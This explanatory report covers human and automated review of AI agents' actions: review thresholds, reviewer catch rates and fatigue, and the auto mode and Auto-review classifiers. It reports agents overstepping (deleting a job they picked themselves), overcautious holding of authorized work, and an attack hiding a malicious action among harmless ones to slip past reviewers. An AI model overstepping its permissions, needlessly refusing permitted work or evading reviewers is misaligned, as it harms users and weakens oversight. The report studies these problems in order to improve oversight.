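Some harms have no agreed price, such as revealing where someone lives to an abusive former partner, but every threshold implies one. If the retailer skips $2 reviews of actions with a 0.1 percent chance of such a disclosure, and its staff would catch every case, it is pricing each disclosure at less than $2,000. Most people would find that far too low. The retailer can also try a range of prices. If an action has a 1 percent chance of harm, the same review is worth its cost at any price above $200, so people who disagree about whether to price the harm at $5,000 or $500,000 can still agree to review the action.

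People's own judgments also leave the price uncertain. de Rooij and colleagues report that most doctors wouldn't treat suspected tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20 to 50 percent, while calculations put the threshold at 2 to 3 percent, possibly because doctors consider causing harm by treating worse than allowing it by not treating. Adding regret and cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent in a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9 to 2.0 percent in a study of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. A retailer whose managers reject a calculated threshold should therefore find out whether they have noticed a cost the calculation omits or are just more comfortable with harm they didn't directly cause.

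### When a fixed rule works better

A fixed rule for a whole class of actions is better than a separate calculation for each one when no plausible estimate would change the decision. Even without an identity check, a record lookup has an expected loss of about 5 cents, far less than the $2 cost of a review. The retailer can let the agent look up records without review and control the total risk in other ways.

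A fixed rule also suits actions whose worst outcome is unacceptable or impossible to estimate, since a good average can hide a serious failure. Lonkar proves this for any weighted score. Suppose a system always gets the sign of a payment wrong, recording money going out as money coming in, but makes no other errors. If signs make up 20 percent of the score, it gets 80 percent and beats a system that scores 70 percent on every measure. Lonkar therefore sets a maximum error rate for each critical kind of field and uses the overall score only to compare systems that stay within every limit. If no threshold meets the limits with the available staff, the organization should not automate the task. For an agent, a deployer would likewise apply its bans and mandatory reviews first, then use the formula for the remaining actions.

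Anthropic's auto mode has similar rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the estimated risk. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule will sometimes block a harmless transfer, but an attacker can't get around it by making the transfer look less risky.

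The formula can also help set a simple limit. For the smaller refunds in the table, a review costs $1.50, 2 percent of the refunds are wrong, and staff catch 60 percent of those. A review therefore breaks even at a refund of 1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or $125. The retailer's existing limit of $100 is slightly strict but easy for staff to remember. If staff caught only 13.6 percent of wrong refunds, the break-even amount would be about $550.

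## How often human reviewers catch a harmful action

When the retailer ranked reviews, it assumed that staff catch 60 percent of harmful actions, but people in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent. The rate for any group of reviewers depends on how many requests they get, how many of those are harmful and what the screen shows them.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor had hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

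The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six. Adding a human reviewer after an automated check helps little if the reviewer also misses most of what the check misses.

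Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but differences between testers could also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start.

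With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. Testers had little to lose in someone else's practice project, and developers might read more carefully with a real customer database at stake. Each tester also saw only one blatantly harmful command, so the result is weak evidence of how often people catch subtler harms. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gave no false-alarm rates for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

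Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists hidden malicious instructions.

### What people do with real requests

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they probably read plans more closely than permission requests. The comparison is imprecise, because someone may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

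By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules cover any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A deployer that sets a very low threshold may therefore end up with less oversight if the people interrupted by approval requests can turn them off.

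Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The figure was similar, at 61 percent, among developers who thoroughly checked most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 percent among those who reported knowing of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more requests. All these figures are self-reported.

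Approval requests can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

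### Why flagged sessions are not a random sample

Anthropic also compared harm in real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. Harms rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, such as deleting rows from a live company database, counted as serious. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

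These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. They could even rank the two modes wrongly if the safety systems flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the flagging rates were reversed, auto mode would look even better than Anthropic reported.

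Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would raise the harm rate in manual sessions even if the reviews were good. The session data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from review quality.

### Rare harms are easier to miss

Approval requests are hard to review partly because few of them are harmful. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

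Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

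People seem to want more evidence before they raise an alarm when the thing they are looking for is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people distinguished targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they were much less willing to report one. The analysis found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, linked missed rare targets to wandering attention in an experiment with 60 people.

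Results from agent studies fit the pattern, though reading a command differs from searching an X-ray. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, participants caught 45 percent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They also had only 12 decisions and no other work, so the higher share of unsafe requests may explain only part of the gap.

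This gives deployers another reason to avoid a very low threshold. If the retailer escalates every address change, staff will see almost only honest customers and come to expect them. Escalating only those with a recent change of email address will raise the share that are fraudulent and give staff more reason to look closely.

### Doctors and drug warnings

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software warns a doctor about a possible danger, such as two drugs that interact badly, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Overriding a warning resembles approving an agent's request.

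Doctors override most warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. Even when warnings concerned very severe drug interactions, doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 over two years, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

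An override is often the right decision, for instance when the patient has already taken both drugs safely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of warning. An override rate therefore doesn't measure how many dangers doctors miss, just as a 97 percent approval rate doesn't measure a reviewer's catch rate. To measure either, someone has to check a sample of the decisions.

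*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes clinics whose software screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 interaction warnings, far more than in Leuven. Experts examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. Screening may have made doctors take the remaining warnings more seriously, although the clinics and warnings also differed from Leuven's in other ways.

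*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care over three and a half years. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the chance of acceptance by 30 percent, so a clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

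But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that crowded and repetitive reminders lowered acceptance more than hard work or the passage of time did. The study was observational, however, and an earlier review had found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. If the New York result carries over to agents, a retailer should first remove repeated requests, such as three separate approvals for one customer's order.

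### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build agents makes good oversight harder. A user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than anyone can read them, and then asks for a decision that depends on all of them. The paper also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rarely need to step in lose track of what is happening and, as they do less of the underlying work over time, lose the skill to recognize a mistake.

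The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more by itself, but they still have to take over in the rare situations it can't handle.

Mitchell and colleagues add that user approvals could create a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. But tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favor agents that write them, which would make later reviewers less careful. An agent that could predict which parts of its work a reviewer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts.

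The paper proposes six groups of remedies. The retailer could apply them as follows:

| Remedy | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Make the reviewer think first | Staff record their own decision on a large refund before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Ask only when judgment is needed | The agent groups 40 refunds for one recalled toaster into a single request |
| Monitor the quality of reviews | A manager looks into it when a reviewer's average time falls from 60 seconds to 10 |
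| Keep skills in practice | Staff handle some refunds from start to finish each week without the agent |
| Limit the workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate to other work |
| Choose the right people | Reviewers know the returns policy and get no bonus for speed |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly accept the objection that better tools would solve the problem. But an agent's explanation can itself make people trust the agent too much, and no screen design can fix a schedule that is too long.

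The evidence above supports the claim about declining attention fairly well, but it gives less support to the claim about lost skills. Much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from developers' own accounts. Showing how quickly overseers' skills decline would require a study that followed the same overseers for months. The training loop is a hypothesis. Some remedies also have drawbacks acknowledged in the paper. Timing every review is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it may wait before clicking.

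### How escalating more can catch less

If reviewers pay less attention as the number of requests grows, sending them more requests can reduce the number of harmful actions they stop. Suppose one reviewer at the retailer catches 17 percent of harmful actions in the first 50 requests of the day and 5 percent after that. This simplifies Anthropic's two figures into a sudden drop. Suppose also that the 50 riskiest requests contain six harmful actions a day and the next 150 contain three more.

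If the retailer escalates only the riskiest 50, the reviewer stops 17 percent of the 6 harmful actions among them, or about one a day. If it escalates all 200 in random order, only a quarter get the better attention, so the reviewer stops an average of 8 percent of the 9 harmful actions, or 0.72 a day. The table shows totals for 100 days, along with two other ways to organize the work.

| Arrangement | Reviews in 100 days | Harmful actions stopped |
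|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, riskiest 50 | 5,000 | 102 |
| One reviewer, all 200 in random order | 20,000 | 72 |
| One reviewer, all 200 with the riskiest first | 20,000 | 117 |
| Four reviewers, 50 each | 20,000 | 153 |

Escalating more requests leads reviewers to catch fewer harmful actions when the catch rate falls by a larger proportion than the number of harmful actions in the queue rises. Here, the number of harmful actions rises by half, but the catch rate falls by more than half. Putting the riskiest requests first avoids this loss, because reviewers then see the additional requests after making the important decisions. Sharing the queue among four people also avoids it, but takes four times as many reviews as the first arrangement to prevent 50 percent more harm.

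Over 100 days, the 200 daily requests include 900 harmful actions, and reviewers miss most of them under all four arrangements. If the retailer could double the catch rate on the riskiest 50 requests each day, one reviewer would stop 204 harmful actions, more than in any row of the table. At catch rates this low, improving each review stops more harmful actions than moving the threshold.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's falling attention by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this attack on a reviewer who stays reliable for only 25 requests. When the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40 percent chance of success. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

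### What would make reviews better

Sending reviewers fewer requests should help most where many of the requests are repetitive and harmless. The retailer can remove duplicates, combine related actions and let the agent take low-risk actions without approval. It can also limit how many requests each reviewer gets before a break.

Requests should also show the result of an action as well as the next step. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the name looks innocent, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private. An ordinary prompt hides this. The study compared four screens, each with 20 people:

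| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect helped slightly more than providing a log, but the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers took twice as long with the fullest screen as with the short description, so they caught slightly fewer unsafe requests per minute. The fullest screen suits a short queue of risky requests better than a long queue of routine ones. At the retailer, refusing 14.2 percent of harmless requests would also turn away about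 28 honest customers in a queue of 200. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a 303-person experiment on deception by agents, likewise recommends making verification easy, along with warnings that interrupt the user's work.

Reviewing a whole plan lets people judge related steps together and replaces many small requests with one. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. So if the retailer approves a plan to refund 40 toasters, its software should stop the agent from refunding a 41st item or sending money to a different card.

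Planted tests can measure the catch rate, as they did for the radiologists. The retailer could add two simulated fraudulent address changes to the queue each day, set up so that approving them has no effect. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 over 50 days, the true catch rate for that kind of fraud would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. A falling rate would be a reason to reduce the queue or give reviewers a break.

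Tests may also make reviewers more alert, but only with many more tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary searches for a rare letter, and people then missed fewer real targets. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, and it depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planted refund fraud would do little to help staff notice a stolen account. At the same ratio, the retailer would need 40 planted cases for every 200 real ones, which would cost $80 a day. For the riskiest cases, a second reviewer may be a better use of the money, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

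## Who judges that an action is minor: fixed rules, the agent or a second model

Human reviewers can only stop harmful actions that reach them, and when an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, they can't sort through them all to decide which need review. A deployer can leave that decision to fixed rules, the agent's own judgment, or a second AI model that checks each action before it runs. Most working systems combine these methods, and each is prone to different mistakes.

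### Lists of allowed actions and spending limits

A fixed rule compares an action with conditions written in advance. The most familiar examples are lists of allowed actions and spending limits, such as the retailer's $100 limit on refunds. A rule takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time and isn't affected by persuasion. If the payment system enforces the limit, the limit holds even when the agent has misunderstood the customer.

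UT Austin's course slides on agent permissions distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask a person. The operating system can block access to files and networks no matter how confused the agent is. The rules on when to ask determine how many prompts the person gets.

Claude Code's users can write rules that allow an action, require the agent to ask, or forbid the action. According to Anthropic, the program checks the prohibitions first, then the rules that require asking, then the permissions, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a user forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a separate rule allowing one harmless command that lists files there has no effect. This order is cautious when rules conflict, but anyone who wants an exception has to rewrite the prohibition.

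These rules match the text of a command rather than its effect, so small differences in wording matter. In Anthropic's example, a rule that allows "ls" followed by a space and any other text covers the command that lists the files in a folder, along with its options. Without the space, the rule also allows "lsof", a different program. A rule meant to permit downloads from one website can also be too narrow and interrupt the user if an option comes before the address.

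A short permission can also cover much more than its author intended. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without a sandbox or approval requests. OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that begins with "python".

Even a precise rule can miss context. Anthropic points out that the same command can send code to a shared repository that belongs to the team, which is routine, or to a public one, which is a leak. The retailer's limit treats an $80 refund for a lost parcel the same as an $80 refund for one that arrived yesterday. A rule can account for such facts only if someone foresaw them and the system can look them up.

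Pochampally wrote a deliberately crude rule to show how well a bad method can score on DelegationBench, the October 2026 test of when agents should ask. The rule searched each scenario for 15 phrases suggesting a missing fact and 14 words suggesting risk, and let the agent act if it found neither. Its decisions matched those of the human annotators 69.1 percent of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models tested.

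But the crude rule gave different decisions for the two scenarios in only 9 of DelegationBench's 48 matched pairs. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in a single feature. The models' rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 46 to 71 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Some of the other scenarios show why risk words are unreliable. In one set, the agent either "permanently deletes" or "removes" a file, and the file is either a disposable cache file or thesis_final.docx. A rule that looks for "permanently" would stop the agent from permanently deleting the cache file but let it remove the thesis. Searching the user's request for risk words wouldn't help much either. OpenAI notes that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy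 data.

### How cautious are models when left to themselves?

An agent can use context that no rule covers, because it has read the customer's messages and looked up the order. But each model has its own level of caution, which the deployer didn't choose.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran an experiment in which eight models chose whether to act or escalate after getting a hint about how accurate each prediction was likely to be. The cases came from records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

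| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100 percent means that, according to the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. When an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 75 percent, and none of the eight models had a threshold within five points of that. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

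The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hint and calculated each model's implied accuracy, meaning the accuracy that would explain how often it still escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 percent). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But a deployer that checked only the average would have missed that the model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some online comments.

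Training fixed part of the problem. Even when told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B chose the option with the lower expected loss only 63.9 percent of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained it on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

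Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 percent because it guessed its accuracy, typically at between 75 and 85 percent. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the threshold is 75 percent, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. Training had taught the model to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. The retailer would have to supply the accuracy figures from its own records, separately for refunds, address changes and closures.

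### Models ask less when they do the work themselves

A model's answer to "should the agent do this?" is also a poor guide to what the model will do. Pochampally asked ten models to judge a proposed action in each of 48 scenarios, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often during the tasks than it had chosen to in its judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0 to 6.7 percent.

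In the tasks, unlike the judgments, the model had to come up with the action itself, it answered in a different format, and nobody mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show which of these changes made the difference. Even among judgments, equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often a model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B but only 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer should therefore test an agent on tasks, with the tools and instructions it will have in practice.

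Clear rules made the models much more consistent. Pochampally gave three of them cases that a written policy settled, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3 to 100 percent. In all six mistakes, a model asked when it should have acted. The same models were also correct at all 17 decision points adapted from a test of retail agents. So the retailer should tell its agent to refund up to $100 for items the warehouse has received, rather than to use its judgment on small refunds. The test cases were mostly artificial and had unambiguous rules, and real policies leave more gaps.

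### Why some tests find too few questions and others too many

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that agents ask far too little. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

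Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39.3 percent when it had to notice gaps in the facts and ask about them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent because its questions resolved only 14 percent of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 percent. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete without asking, so the drop doesn't predict how agents do on ordinary work.

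*SteerBench-Work* found the opposite problem. It tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on proposed workplace actions, giving them the evidence for and against each one. The models wrongly held back authorized work 28.1 percent of the time and allowed unsafe work 1.0 percent of the time.

The models did worst when a safe action resembled a famous scandal. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has called unlawful, and all 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the matching scenario, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed verifications confirm the debt and the legal basis, but 24 of the 30 combinations wrongly held that notice too.

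The rate of needless holds is uncertain. In 17 of the 106 scenarios, the test software added a warning after finding a risk word, and in two of them the word was only part of an audit tool's name. Leaving out all 17 lowers the rate to 19.4 percent. Using the majority view of three outside raters as the answer key raises it to 41.1 percent. In every version of the calculation, needless holds far outnumber unsafe approvals.

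The tests disagree mainly because they give models different jobs and hide different things.

| Test | The model's job | What makes the case hard | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Finish a task | Essential facts are missing, and nothing marks the gaps | Guessing |
| SteerBench-Work | Allow or hold one described action | Warning signs are visible, but the evidence resolves them | Holding authorized work |
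| DelegationBench | Judge an action, then do the task | The user's permission is ambiguous | Asking less when doing the task |

*SteerBench-Work* shows the model a dangerous action and tells it to decide whether the agent may proceed, whereas in HiL-Bench the model has to discover the problem itself while working on a task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent, because many gaps appear only once the work is under way. DelegationBench supports this explanation, since it tested the same models in both roles and found them less likely to ask when they were doing the work.

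An agent may also notice a problem too late. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should complete and one it should decline. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of the pairs. Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. For instance, an agent might cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, leaving the traveler with no flight.

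Telling an agent to be more careful is therefore too blunt. The instruction might lead the agent to ask about a missing fact, but it could also lead the agent to delay refunds that the policy plainly allows. More reasoning doesn't always help either. In *SteerBench-Work*, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 58.5 to 76.4 percent but lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 92.8 to 83.4 percent.

Training models to ask better questions looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model found more gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks also helped it with programming, and vice versa.

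### Auto mode, step by step

If models are more cautious as judges than as workers, a deployer can have one model do the task and another judge its actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent working on a task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode on every plan. When the agent proposes an action, the system goes through these steps:

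1. It applies the user's own prohibitions and any rules that require asking.
2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions that the user has specifically permitted. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the later checks.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project, since programmers can usually see and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
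4. It sends everything else to the two-stage classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage answers only yes or no, and the second reasons through anything the first has blocked.
5. If both stages block the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because they may contain misleading text from outside. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest harms when it saw only the actions, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

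This leaves the classifier without some useful facts. If the agent cancels a computing job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 kinds of forbidden behavior, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It has to judge the action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier examines the script as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block that because the job might belong to someone else. A retailer's agent could make the same mistake with "cancel my order".

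In the March 2026 tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the full classifier missed about nine of 52 real overreaching actions (17 percent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

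Anthropic considers 17 percent a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. Few people seem to review that carefully, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment missed far more dangerous commands than auto mode did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

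Auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there, it ends the session. This limit stops an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that the classifier allows on the first attempt. It can also stop harmless work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

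### How Codex divides the decision

OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. Its *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex. The sandbox mode controls which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy controls when it has to ask for approval.

| Approval policy | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| Untrusted | Runs only commands it knows to be safe, and asks about the rest |
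| On request | Works freely inside the sandbox, and asks before going beyond it |
| Never | Doesn't ask, and does what it can within the sandbox |
| Granular | Asks about some kinds of request, and automatically refuses others |

An agent set to "never" ask for approval can be very safe or very risky, depending on its sandbox. In a read-only sandbox it can only look at files, while with no sandbox it can do anything the user can do. A deployer therefore can't use the number of times an agent asks to judge how much freedom it has.

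Codex recommends the on-request policy for projects under version control and read-only access for other folders, and it keeps network access off by default. It also protects its own settings folder, even when it can edit everything around that folder. Some rules depend on other people's labels. Codex always asks before using an outside tool that the tool's developer has labeled destructive, but this doesn't help if the developer left out the label.

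Codex users can answer approval requests themselves or send them to Auto-review, a second agent. Auto-review approves high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorization, and it refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Auto-review gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could check where the name "abc123" came from, but the agent's account of its work might also bias its decision. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

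Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review failed to refuse 9.7 percent of overreaching actions. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. In a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent. Since people approve almost everything, some of the other 0.9 percent may have been requests that the users should have refused.

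A model reviewer still needs good fixed rules. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it reach expected websites, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Can a model catch another model's mistakes?

A model reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent, because both may come from the same company and have learned from similar data. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, a similar model could easily make the same mistake.

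*SteerBench-Work* shows that models from different companies can make the same mistake. One scenario, which resembles a well-known controversy over the Apple Card, involves raising a credit card customer's limit after signed fairness checks. All 30 combinations, using models from five companies, wrongly held the increase. That error was cautious, and the more dangerous error, unsafe approval, occurred only 15 times in 1,500 chances, too few to show how often models share it.

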